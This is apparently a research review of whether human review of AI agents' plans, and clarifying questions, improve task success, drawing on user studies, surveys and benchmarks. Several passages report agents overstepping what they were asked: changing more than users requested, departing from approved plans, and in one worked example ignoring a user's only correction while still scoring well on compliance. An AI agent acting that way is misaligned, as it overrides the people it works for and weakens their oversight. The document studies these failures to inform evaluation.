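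- The "stepwise" tool was more like a series of checkpoints. It dealt with one part of the task at a time and showed the result before proposing the next.
- The chat tool wrote and ran code for the whole task at once, and the user asked for corrections afterwards.

Eighteen people who regularly analysed data in Python each did two tasks with each tool. They said the phasewise and stepwise tools gave them more control and made it easier to check and correct the AI. Kazemitabaar and colleagues found no difference in task success or completion time between the tools.

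This is surprising at first, because the tasks favored editing. The researchers planted two problems in each task, such as a column of tags in which only the first tag had a capital letter. When they ran every task ten times on each tool without human help, the AI failed every time. Participants also knew they were supposed to find the AI's mistakes.

However, the procedure may have hidden a difference in success between the tools. When participants thought they had finished, the experimenter checked the answer and offered up to two hints, one for each planted problem. Participants who had missed a problem during planning could therefore still fix it, whichever tool they used, but people working outside a laboratory would not get those hints. Because the AI never succeeded alone, the study also could not measure how often people spoil a plan that would have worked, or how much time they waste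 reading one.

Feng, Pu and colleagues built Cocoa, a research tool that lets the user and the agent share a plan and revise it partway through the run, so it combines plan review with checkpoints. Kumar and colleagues borrowed the idea for their prototype. They cite the work on Cocoa as evidence that editable plans make a tool more usable, but that doesn't establish whether such plans improve task success.

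### Plans in software projects

Programmers have used plan review more than anyone else, but most of the published evidence describes how they use it and what they think of it. New designs often come without a user study. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026), for instance, walks through examples of using a browser screen to edit an agent's plan.

Researchers can look for effects in the plans themselves, because some coding tools save a plan as a text file that a developer can store in the project's repository, the shared record of its code. Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, searched 36,710 repositories on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They found 85 plan files in 10 of them. One project contained 66 of the files, and a single developer had contributed 67 across two projects, so the sample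 mostly reflects one person's habits.

Plan review may be more common than the low count suggests, because Cursor introduced its plan mode only in October 2025, many plans never leave the developer's own computer, and the search covered only three standard folders. But a saved file is poor evidence of review, because the repository does not show whether anyone read the plan or whether the agent followed it. Developers had revised only seven of the 85 files after first saving them, although they could have made changes before then.

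The files averaged 876 words, and the longest had 5,227. At around 240 words a minute, a developer would need nearly four minutes to read an average plan and more than twenty to read the longest, not counting time spent looking up the code it mentioned. Plans in the spreadsheet prototype had at most seven sentences, so the extra 1.6 minutes in that study is probably too low an estimate for software work.

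Abubakar and colleagues call the effect of plans on outcomes the most pressing open question. They recommend that a plan cover the steps to take, the files to change and the way to test the result, based on what the plan files most often contained. They did not compare the code produced from plans with and without those parts.

Companies that build their own agents could answer the question more directly, since they can see both the plan and what happened next. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeGen, an agent built by the Brazilian software company Zup. CodeGen originally began acting as soon as it received a request. Developers with complex or high-stakes tasks wanted to check its strategy first, so the team added a planning mode that let them change or reject the plan. Pinto and colleagues say this improved control and confidence,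 but give no figures for success, time or rework. CodeGen already logs every action for later analysis, so much of the necessary data may exist.

### Atlassian's figures from request to merged code

*Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) describes HULA, an agent that engineers at Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, used on real work. An engineer picks an issue (a written description of a bug or feature), and HULA lists the files it would change. The engineer can correct the list. HULA then writes a plan for each file, which the engineer can edit, regenerate or approve. It writes code only after approval, and the engineer checks that code before opening a pull request, a request for colleagues to review the change and merge it into the product.

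The table follows 663 issues through this process.

| Stage | Issues | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer started with an issue | 663 | |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% |
| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% |
| Engineer opened a pull request | 95 | 25% |
| Colleagues merged it | 56 | 59% |

Engineers approved 82% of the plans, but only 13% of the approved plans led to merged code, so approval was a poor guide to whether code would be merged. Some good plans may have failed because HULA wrote bad code from them. Engineers could also copy the code to a separate branch and finish it themselves, so the time spent on an issue with no pull request was not always wasted.

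Other figures suggest that many of the plans were weak. In a survey, 41% of participants agreed that HULA's plans matched the issue accurately. Before the launch, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues tested HULA without human help on 369 completed Atlassian issues, and on average it identified 30% of the files that engineers had changed. On a public set of programming problems, it identified 86% of the files. Atlassian's issues had much shorter descriptions, which may have given the agent less information.

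If live plans were as incomplete as those in the test, engineers either corrected many of them or approved plans with files missing. They may also have reserved HULA for simpler issues. The approval rate alone doesn't show which of these happened.

Engineers believed that HULA reduced development time, especially on straightforward tasks, but people can badly misjudge how long work takes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which experienced programmers thought AI tools had sped them up when they had actually taken 19% longer. Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* covers a larger number of users and reports about 900 merged pull requests, but all of these went through the same approval stage, so there are none without it for comparison.

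### How closely developers look before they approve

In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers about how they work with coding agents, including how closely they look before approving an action. These approval questions covered individual actions during a run, such as executing a command or reading a file, but not plans. The results are still a reason to be cautious about treating approvals as evidence of review.

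Of the 203 developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The rate was similar among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) and everyone else (67%), a difference well within chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). Wu and colleagues stress that these associations do not show cause and effect. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also face more approval prompts, although the association remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents.

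Users may read a plan more carefully than the twentieth request to run a command, because the plan appears once and describes the whole job. The survey provides some evidence that developers want a say at that stage. Only 34% of respondents gave their agents a high degree of independence in planning, the lowest share for any of 11 activities, compared with 53% for testing. The most common reason for stepping in during a run, selected by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. In principle, a user could catch some of those misunderstandings in a written plan.

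Another 51% stepped in because the agent changed more than they had asked for. Plan review would help only if the plan included the extra changes. Respondents who had this problem were also more likely to want the agent to check in when it departed from its original plan (59% against 34%), which requires a checkpoint during the run.

### Why usage records can't show that review helped

People tend to review an agent's plans for tasks they expect to go wrong, which can make a helpful review step look harmful. Suppose a team gives an agent 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and reviews the plan for 20 of the easy tasks and 80 of the hard ones. Suppose also that review makes no difference to easy tasks but raises success on hard ones from 50% to 60%.

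| | Plan reviewed | Plan not reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 19 of 20 succeed | 76 of 80 succeed |
| Hard tasks | 48 of 80 succeed | 10 of 20 succeed |
| All tasks | 67 of 100 succeed | 86 of 100 succeed |

The team's records would show a success rate 19 points lower with plan review, even though review helped on hard tasks and did no harm on easy ones.

The bias can also make review look better than it is. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much independence they gave their agents, while differences between types of work explained about 2%. People who choose plan review may therefore be unusually cautious, and may also test the finished code more thoroughly. Their results could be better even if reading the plan didn't help.

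An approval stage also complicates evaluation because it removes cases. If engineers reject the worst plans and do those jobs by hand, the remaining runs will succeed more often even if the engineers improved none of the plans. Rejecting a hopeless plan can save time, but an evaluation has to count the work then done without the agent. HULA's 59% merge rate is particularly selective because it excludes every issue that dropped out before the pull request.

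Before-and-after comparisons avoid some of this, but other changes can also affect the results. While Zup was developing CodeGen, it also made the agent replace short passages of code instead of rewriting whole files, and told it to read a file before editing it. Pinto and colleagues credit improvements to the agent's tools with making it more reliable. If Zup's success rate had risen after planning mode arrived, the company would have had trouble telling which change was responsible. Developers also get better at writing requests as they get used to an agent.

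Abubakar and colleagues propose a more careful comparison of changes made with and without a plan in the project with 66 plan files. They would measure how quickly teammates merged each change and how often someone later reversed it, while accounting for the author and the size of the change. Accounting for the author would deal with differences between cautious and careless developers. But the same developer may write plans for trickier jobs, and two changes of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty. Adjusting for size could also hide a benefit, since a good plan might keep the agent from changing more than it needs to. A team could avoid these problems if it can choose at random which tasks get a plan review.

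## Weak and strong agents: whether a better plan changes the result

Before asking anyone to review plans, a team can give the agent plans known to be good and count how often it still fails. An agent that fails about as often with good plans as with its own will gain little from plan review, however careful the reviewers are.

### The known-good-plan test

The team runs each task twice, once with the agent's own first plan and once with a plan that someone has checked or followed successfully. If the agent fails with its own plan but succeeds with the other, the problem is probably a planning failure. If it fails both times, it couldn't carry out a workable plan, which is an execution failure.

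The gap between the two success rates is the most that plan repair alone can add, because it is what a reviewer would achieve by fixing every flaw and introducing no errors. Suppose that a share $f$ of first plans are flawed, that flawed plans always fail, and that the agent succeeds with a good plan with probability $e$. Its success rate is then $(1-f)e$ with first plans and $e$ with good plans, so the gap is

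$$e-(1-f)e = fe$$

The table applies this to three imaginary agents.

| Agent | Flawed first plans | Success with good plans | Success with first plans | Most that plan repair can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Middling | 30% | 70% | 49% | 21 points |
| Strong | 5% | 90% | 85.5% | 4.5 points |

The weak agent writes flawed plans most often, but perfect review would help it only half as much as it would help the middling agent, because the weak agent usually fails even with a good plan. Review would help even less if an agent sometimes recovers from a flawed plan by itself.

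Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, gave agents known good plans for 104 tasks on live websites. A model drafted the plans from steps that experts had marked as essential, and the researchers corrected them by hand. Even with these plans, agents succeeded on only 36.4% of tasks with GPT-5 nano, 29.2% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17.3% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With GPT-5 nano, these plans worked better than plans the agent wrote in ordinary language, but only slightly better than plans it wrote in PDDL, a formal language that spells out what must be true before and after each step.

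In one task, the agent had to find deals at one Six Flags amusement park. Its plan included selecting the park, but the agent failed three times to choose it from a drop-down menu. A reviewer would have had no reason to change that step. Overall, about a third of GPT-5 nano's actions had no effect on the page.

These were small, cheap models, so the best current agents would probably do much better. The study also used a model to judge whether each task had succeeded, although its judgements matched the researchers' in 43 of the 50 cases they checked.

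Aghzal and colleagues also let the agent write a new plan after its first attempt failed. Its success rate rose, even though the new plans in ordinary language matched the human plans less closely than the first ones had. By then the agent had seen the pages it was working on, but a user reviewing the first plan has to do so before the agent has seen them.

Chance can easily distort this test. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, ran a coding agent three times on each of 497 software issues with the same plan. The result changed between runs on 96 issues with GPT-5 mini and on 210 with DeepSeek-R1. A team that runs each plan only once could mistake this variation for an effect of the plan.

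The plan also has to suit the agent. Liu and colleagues told agents to run a project's existing tests before doing anything else, a sensible precaution. The agent using DeepSeek-V3 then fixed fewer issues, perhaps because the long test output interfered with its search for the bug. A test of plan repair will underestimate what the repair could add if the "good" plan doesn't suit the agent.

### Agent+P: better routes through an app

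Experiments that change the plan without a human reviewer can show whether better plans help when nobody has to spot the flaws. Ma, Xiao and Ye (2025), in *Agent+P*, describe a system that supplies plans to agents operating Android apps. It works in four stages:

1. It analyses the app's code to draw a map of the screens and the actions that lead from one to another.
2. A language model picks the screen that the user's request requires.
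3. A symbolic planner, a conventional program that searches for a valid sequence of actions, finds the shortest route to that screen.
4. The system translates the route into ordinary language, and the agent follows it.

As the agent works, Agent+P corrects the map and can choose a new target or route.

Ma and colleagues added it to four existing agents and tested them on apps where agents often fail.

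| Base agent | Success alone | Success with Agent+P | Steps alone | Steps with Agent+P | Seconds alone | Seconds with Agent+P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileUse | 9.1% | 11.4% | 20.5 | 19.6 | 256 | 219 |
| DroidRun | 15.9% | 28.4% | 5.2 | 17.1 | 33 | 100 |
| T3A | 24.3% | 38.6% | 17.9 | 13.4 | 114 | 96 |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 58.1% | 62.8% | 22.4 | 12.6 | 325 | 330 |

The weakest agent gained about two points, the two in the middle gained 12 to 14, and the strongest gained less than five. This resembles the imaginary example, but there were only about 44 tasks. With plan review, MobileUse completed one more task and OpenAI's agent about two more. T3A's 24.3% appears to be 9 successes out of 37 tasks, while its 38.6% fits 17 out of 44, so its gain may partly reflect a different set of tasks.

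A better plan didn't always save time. DroidRun took three times as long with Agent+P because, on its own, it tended to fail quickly. OpenAI's agent took 44% fewer steps with Agent+P but slightly more time. In a separate test where agents only had to find each app's privacy policy, DroidRun succeeded 60% of the time with or without Agent+P, but needed 38% fewer steps with it.

When Ma and colleagues replaced Agent+P's symbolic planner with two simpler search methods, T3A's success rate fell from 38.6% to 25.0% and 22.7%, about the same as without Agent+P. This is good evidence that a better plan can change the result for the same agent. But a user's edits are likely to add less than Agent+P did, because a human reviewer seldom has a map of every screen in an app and plan review at the start doesn't include later corrections to the route.

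### When the agent obeys the plan but does no better

A user's edit can change what an agent does without improving the result. Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, wrote pairs of plans that were identical except for which piece of information the agent should look up first. In one pair, for choosing a hotel in Paris, one plan started with the ratings and the other with the prices.

The researchers first watched the agent during short stretches they call decision windows. Each window began at a prepared point in the task and usually ended when the agent looked up one of the two pieces of information, though it could also end for another reason, such as an error or a reply without a lookup. There were 3,200 windows across 160 tasks. The agent had one of the paired plans in some windows and no plan in the others.

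On shopping tasks, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna looked up the first item in 85% of windows when it had no plan, 91% when the plan put that item first, and 0.3% when the plan put the other item first. Putting the first item first made little difference because that plan mostly told the agent to do what it would have done anyway. Li and colleagues call the mistake of concluding from that small difference that the agent ignores plans the "default trap".

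So an agent may reliably follow an edit to its plan even if approving the original plan changes nothing, but that doesn't mean the edit is worth making. Li and colleagues also ran 1,080 full-task episodes, in which three models each attempted 40 tasks three times with each of two plans and three times without one. On the shopping and airline tasks, having a plan changed the success rate by −6.7 to +5.1 percentage points, and none of these differences was clearly distinguishable from zero. On a third set of 12 tasks, the changes ranged from −19.4 to +8.3 points. In the airline tasks, an agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash always followed the order it was given, but its success rate was 31% without a plan and 31% or 33% with one, and it used about 50% more tokens with either plan.

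This experiment does not test whether people can improve results by repairing flawed plans, because both orders were acceptable by design. The researchers also did not compare plans that a judge had rated better or worse. They relied heavily on GPT-5.4 mini, which prepared and reviewed the plans for the full tasks, played the customers, and judged part of the result on five of the 15 shopping tasks. Fixed checks, such as inspecting the final database, decided success on the other tasks. GPT-5.4 mini was also one of the three agents under test, so its errors in one role could match its errors in another.

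In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had a model rate each plan for simulated household tasks from 0 to 3, then compared the ratings with results. Within each model and planning method, the correlation between a plan's rating and success never exceeded 0.18. Most average ratings were above 2.4, which left little room for a strong correlation, and a human judge might have noticed different flaws. Still, a high rating from a model is a poor reason to expect success.

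How the agent carried out its plan mattered much more. With DeepSeek-V4, a general-purpose agent given plans as text succeeded 48% of the time, with an average plan rating of 2.84. A different system, which divided the task into nested goals and handed them out one by one, reached about 85% with plans rated 2.72. The two systems also used different types of plan, so execution may not explain the whole gap. But Oota and colleagues also compared the general-purpose agent with and without its own written plan, using three models on four sets of tasks. Success rose in six of the 12 comparisons and fell in the other six, never by more than five points.

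### Do better agents need less plan review?

If the tasks stay the same, reviewers will probably have fewer plans to fix with better models. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) reports that plans still failed an automatic validity check after an attempted repair in 23% of turns with gpt-oss-20b, 19% with Qwen3-32B and 4% with GPT-5 mini. A plan can pass that check and still contain unnecessary steps or have steps in the wrong order, so the share of flawed plans may be higher.

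Some models still plan poorly, though. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) covers four models on problems that took 2 to 30 actions. The models usually failed to reach the goal, often because they tried actions that were impossible at that point. Software can catch many such errors without taking the user's time, so the user could focus on whether the plan matches what they intended.

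But people also give better agents longer tasks. METR, a research organisation, estimates each AI model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, although a later correction reduced some recent figures by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, the most that METR's tasks could reliably measure.

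The 80% horizon is shorter but more relevant to someone who wants to let an agent work unsupervised, because an agent that fails half the time needs a lot of checking.

Longer tasks can make a flawed plan more expensive even when flaws are rarer. Suppose an older agent starts with a flawed plan on 20% of its ten-minute runs, and a newer one on 5% of its three-hour runs. If nobody notices until the end, the older agent wastes an average of two minutes per task and the newer one wastes nine. (A later section calculates how common flaws must be for review to repay its time.)

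However, fixing the plan rescues a run only if the agent then carries out the plan correctly. If each step has a 99% chance of success and the agent can't recover from errors, it will complete a good 20-step plan 82% of the time, but a good 200-step plan only 13% of the time. If the three-hour run had 200 such steps, fixing the plan would save an average of about 1.2 minutes per task instead of nine. Real agents recover from some errors, so this example is too pessimistic, but it shows why plan review isn't automatically more valuable for longer tasks.

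Plan review therefore plausibly matters less as agents improve on a fixed set of tasks, but not as a general rule. It could become more valuable if agents get much better at carrying out long plans but still sometimes misunderstand what the user wants.

METR's time horizons don't show whether a better plan would change the result, because they measure success on the whole task. A run that failed because of a bad plan counts the same as one that failed because of a later mistake. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, whether bad plans cause most of those failures or hardly any. The horizons are also based on how long tasks take humans, so they don't show how many minutes of the agent's work a wrong start would waste.

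### What to look for in an agent's logs

A team that already uses an agent can estimate how much plan review might help from its past runs. It needs the original request, the plan, the actions, what the agent saw after each action, and the final result. It can then take a random sample of failed runs and look for the earliest mistake that led to each failure. Three figures are particularly useful:

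- **Failures traceable to the plan.** The result would have been wrong even if the agent had followed the plan exactly. The team should also note whether a user could have spotted the flaw before the run began.
- **Failures that arose later.** The plan was sound, but the agent chose the wrong date, misread a page or met something that nobody could have predicted.
- **Departures from the plan.** The agent skipped a step, changed the order or added something. The team should count these in successful runs too.

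Blaming a failure on the plan is a guess until someone corrects the plan and runs the task again. If the agent still fails repeatedly, the plan wasn't the only problem. In He and colleagues' experiment, about a third of runs with top-rated plans still failed.

Departures from the plan can be common. Oota and colleagues checked whether the general-purpose agent completed all the steps of its plan in order. On the household tasks, it did so for 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, depending on the model, but only 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven. These figures are approximate, because the automatic check agreed only modestly with human reviewers, who agreed with each other to about the same degree. It would help to have two people label some of the same runs and settle what counts as a departure.

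Some departures from a plan are reasonable. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when the problem was easy, and that it followed the plan slightly less closely in runs where it fixed the issue than in runs where it didn't. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan more closely in their successful runs. Reminding the agent of the plan every five steps raised success with all four models in the study, so a team that finds harmful departures could try reminders before adding another review.

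An overall compliance score can also hide the departure that matters most. Liu and colleagues combine three fractions by multiplying them and taking the cube root: how many planned stages happened, how many happened in the right order, and how far the agent kept to the planned kinds of work. Suppose the user in the Amsterdam example moves the return search ahead of the first booking, but the agent goes back to its original order. All six steps happen, five of them can still count as being in order, and the agent adds nothing. The score is

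$$\left(1 \times \tfrac{5}{6} \times 1\right)^{1/3} \approx 0.94$$

The agent ignored the user's only correction and still scored 94%. The logs should therefore record each edit the user made and whether the agent followed it.

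## Ambiguous goals: reviewing a plan or answering a question

Testing an agent with known good plans requires someone who knows what a good plan is. When a request is ambiguous, often only the user knows, so the agent has to ask a question, show the user its plan, or guess.

### Why a stronger agent can still guess wrong

An agent makes a planning mistake when it understands the goal but pursues it badly, such as by buying an outbound ticket before looking for a return. A better agent would make fewer of these mistakes. When a request is ambiguous, the agent lacks a fact about what the user wants, and planning skill doesn't supply it.

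*ClarEval* (2026), a test of how coding agents handle ambiguous instructions, describes a user who asks an agent to "organize" a list. CodeLlama-70B assumed this meant sorting by ID in ascending order and wrote the code. GPT-5 Coder asked whether the user wanted the list sorted, and in which order.

Suppose that 70% of people who make this request want ascending order and the rest want descending order. An agent with no other information does best by always choosing ascending order, but it will still be wrong for 30% of users, even if its code has no bugs. More generally, if a share $p_i$ of users mean reading $i$ of a request, an agent that doesn't ask can succeed at most $\max_i p_i$ of the time.

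A stronger agent can raise that limit by finding clues, such as other lists in the same project that are all in descending order, but some preferences can't be inferred from the files.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way to separate the two problems. Before each action, the agent scores its confidence in the action and, separately, how much the request leaves open. On the second scale, 0 means the goal specifies everything, 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. If this score reaches a set threshold, the agent must ask for clarification. An agent could then be confident that it can sort the list but still ask which order to use. The method depends on the agent noticing that the request doesn't specify the order.

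### The same assumption in two plans

A plan can expose an assumption that the agent did not ask about, but only if the plan includes that assumption. In a user study of Magentic-UI, Mozannar and colleagues asked participants to find out how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets. While looking up the prices, the agent assumed that one participant was not a Washington resident.

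Imagine that the agent had begun with this plan:

1. Find day-ticket prices for visitors from outside Washington.
2. Find annual-pass prices for the family.
3. Calculate the saving over four visits.

A user who lives in Seattle could correct step 1 in a few seconds. But the agent could just as easily have written a more general plan:

1. Find the prices of day tickets and annual passes.
2. Calculate the saving over four visits.

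The plan has no errors, and it fits residents and non-residents equally well. The user approves it, the agent uses the non-resident prices, and the answer is wrong. A more careful reader might mention where they live, but only if they already know that it affects the price. The agent may not know this either until it opens the aquarium's website.

Magentic-UI's plans are often short enough to leave such gaps. In tests without a user, the median plan had two steps on three of the four sets of tasks. Longer plans would expose more assumptions but take more effort to read. Five of the 12 people in the user study found the plans wordy or said they packed several ideas into one step. Mozannar and colleagues suggest marking the steps on which the agent needs feedback so users can safely ignore the others. That would save reading time, but the agent probably wouldn't mark an assumption it hadn't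 identified.

### How Magentic-UI plans with the user

Magentic-UI combines questions with plan review:

1. The user types a request. If it is too vague to plan, such as "book a flight", the agent asks a question.
2. The agent drafts a plan. It can search the web or use a saved plan from an earlier task. Each step has a title, some details and the name of the component that will do the work, such as the one that operates the browser.
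3. The user can edit the plan or ask for a new one. The agent produces an updated plan for review, and the process repeats until the user accepts one.
4. The agent carries out the plan step by step, keeping track of whether the current step is complete.
5. If the agent decides that it needs a different plan, it writes one and asks the user to approve it before continuing.

Being able to return to the plan is an advantage over the interface in He and colleagues' experiment, where participants could not change the plan once execution had begun. If the agent discovers halfway through that residents pay less, it can bring the question back to the user. However, the component carrying out a step can take several actions and change its approach without returning to the planning stage, so the user can't approve every change.

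Seven of the 12 participants edited plans before the run, usually to add their own preferences. This is some evidence that people use plan review to supply information the agent lacks. But three participants complained that the agent didn't incorporate their changes, and five wanted it to ask more questions when a task was vague. One of the five wanted restaurant recommendations and would have liked the agent to ask about their budget and whether they were vegan. For these five, being able to edit the plan didn't fully replace being asked questions. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether either method improved the results.

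### The simulated-user experiment

Mozannar and colleagues measured accuracy in a separate experiment in which language models simulated the user. The experiment used 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code. The agent ran on GPT-4o.

They tried two simulated users, neither of which could use tools. One ran on o4-mini, which outperforms GPT-4o on many tasks, but had no extra information. The other ran on GPT-4o and had notes on each task, including a human-written plan for solving it. Each simulated user gave feedback on the agent's plan, helped during the run if the agent got stuck and asked, and supplied a final answer if the agent didn't.

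| Arrangement | Correct answers | Tasks where the agent asked for help | Requests per task, where it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user | 30.3% | | |
| Simulated user with a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| Simulated user with notes on the task | 51.9% | 10% | 1.1 |

These are large gains, but Mozannar and colleagues did not separate help with the plan from later help. With the well-informed user, the agent got about 35 more tasks right. It asked for help on about 16 tasks and relied on the user for the final answer on about 29. Even if some of these tasks overlap, help during and after the run could account for the whole gain, so we can't tell how much plan feedback contributed, if anything.

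The final answers are a particular problem because the notes often contained the correct one. The researchers had to adjust the simulated user's instructions to stop it from giving the answer away, and it still did so in 6% of the tasks where the agent produced its own final answer. When the agent produced none, the simulated user was supposed to answer, and it may have taken the answer from the notes, which isn't plan review.

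With the stronger model as the user, the agent got about 20 more tasks right but asked for help on only about seven. Requests for help can't explain most of this gain, so either plan feedback or final answers from the user must have contributed. Mozannar and colleagues don't report how often this user supplied the final answer. Their software has separate switches for planning with the user and for help during the run, so another experiment could settle the question fairly easily.

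GAIA is also a poor test of ambiguous requests. One of its questions asks what check digit a botanical database's ID number would have if it were a book's ISBN. The question has only one correct answer, so the simulated users could help with how to find it but had no ambiguity to resolve.

Mozannar and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real user can step in at any time. This assumes that real users are otherwise as dependable as simulated ones. But real users, unlike a language model, can get tired of reading plans and start to skim them. They also misread things, or notice a problem and let it go. In the 12-person study, one participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent was looking for aquarium prices somewhere other than the official website.

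The 10% request rate also understates the user's work, because it appears to cover only requests for help during the run. A real user would also have had to review the plans.

### Removing information from coding tasks

Researchers have tested clarifying questions more directly by deleting information from a request and seeing whether the agent can get it back by asking. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started with the 500 software issues in SWE-Bench Verified, a standard benchmark in which an agent changes a program's code and automated tests check the result. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each issue as a short summary without details such as code snippets and error messages, and told it to make the summary too abstract for a coding agent to solve the issue.

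Each agent then worked under three conditions:

- **Full:** it received the original issue, along with hints from the developers' discussion.
- **Hidden:** it received only the summary and could not ask anything.
- **Interaction:** it received the summary and had to question a simulated user, which had the full issue, the hints and the names of the files to change.

The simulated user was another copy of GPT-4o. It answered from the information it had, and otherwise replied that it didn't know.

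All six models did significantly better when they could ask questions, with success rates up to 74% higher in relative terms than in the Hidden condition. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate was 89% of its rate in the Full condition. The equivalent figure was up to 80% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, 59% for DeepSeek-V2, and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B.

These percentages compare an agent's success when it can ask questions with its success on full issues. They don't give the share of lost success that the questions recovered. If an agent solves 60% of full issues, 40% of summaries without questions and 48% with them, it has reached 80% of its full performance but recovered only 40% of the loss. The figures for the newer models need some caution. Vijayvargiya and colleagues give success rates below 50% for both Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder in one part of their analysis,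 but their breakdown by type of question implies about 62% and 55%.

Asking more questions didn't reliably produce better results. Qwen 3 Coder asked about six per task, and Claude Sonnet 4 about four. The Claude Sonnet models tended to explore the code first and ask only about what they couldn't find there, while DeepSeek-V2 often asked for technical details that the user didn't have. Asking questions didn't shorten the work either. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 75 steps when it could ask and 65 when it couldn't.

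*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* describes a related method, which trains agents by rewarding questions that narrow down what the user wants rather than questions that merely sound fluent or polite. A user's time is limited, so how much the questions reveal seems a better target than how many the agent asks.

### Whether agents know when to ask

In the Interaction condition, the instructions told the agent that the user had left out helpful details. Most users won't know they have left anything out, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran another experiment in which the agent received either a full issue or a summary and decided for itself whether to ask. A neutral prompt told it to ask if anything was unclear, and a stronger one told it that success depended on having all the relevant details.

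| Model | Summaries where it failed to ask, neutral prompt | Full issues where it asked anyway, neutral prompt | Summaries where it failed to ask, strong prompt | Full issues where it asked anyway, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
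| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 did reasonably well on both counts, and only with the strong prompt. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question, although it was one of the two models in the group that were best at programming. When urged to ask questions, Llama 3.1 70B asked about almost everything, which would quickly irritate a user who had written a complete request.

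The summaries were also unusually vague. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that they had fewer technical details, such as error messages, than real issues that people had judged incomplete. A request with one small gap may be harder to recognise as incomplete than one missing most of its details, so agents could do worse in ordinary use.

In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) tried to improve on this by using one agent to spot missing information and another to write the code. On an underspecified version of SWE-Bench Verified, their system solved 69.4% of issues, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. It asked fewer questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. The results are encouraging, but dividing the work between agents could have helped in other ways too.

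A later test was less favourable. *CONTRA* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that agents often fail to ask necessary questions with either simple prompting or the method in *Ask or Assume?*. The tests used coding agents built on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the problem doesn't seem limited to the older models in *Ambig-SWE*.

### Clarifying before the run or after a failure

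Clearer instructions can help even capable agents, but the benefit varies a lot. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares agents' success with the original instructions, with clarified instructions, and on a second attempt after a failure. In one version of the second attempt, a simulated user gave the agent feedback based on its actions and test result.

| Agent's model | Original instructions | Clarified instructions | Plain retry | Retry with feedback |
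|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 64.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude | 70.2% | 73.1% | 73.2% | 77.4% |
| Kimi | 50.8% | 55.5% | 62.3% | 72.7% |

With GPT-5, clarifying the request beforehand worked better than just trying again. With Claude there was almost no difference, and with Kimi a plain retry was better. Feedback after a failure worked best with all three, but it came from a simulated user with access to the test's results. A real user would first have to notice that something was wrong, and some tasks, such as buying a non-refundable plane ticket, don't allow a second attempt.

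### Choosing between a question and a plan

A question such as "Do you live in Washington?" usually takes less reading than a plan and makes clear exactly what the user has to decide. In a plan, the user has to find the doubtful assumption among steps that may otherwise be correct. In the spreadsheet study, people gave far more of their requirements in reply to questions than after seeing the plan. But a plan can reveal an assumption that the agent didn't recognise as one.

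| Situation in the aquarium task | Clarifying question | Plan review |
|---|---|---|
| Agent realises that it doesn't know where the user lives | Agent can ask | User can correct it if the agent writes its guess into the plan |
| Agent assumes that the user is a non-resident and writes this in the plan | Agent doesn't ask | User can correct it |
| Agent makes the same assumption but writes only "find the prices" | Agent doesn't ask | User can't see it |
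| Agent discovers the resident price during the run | Agent can ask at that point | User can correct it only if the agent returns with a new plan |

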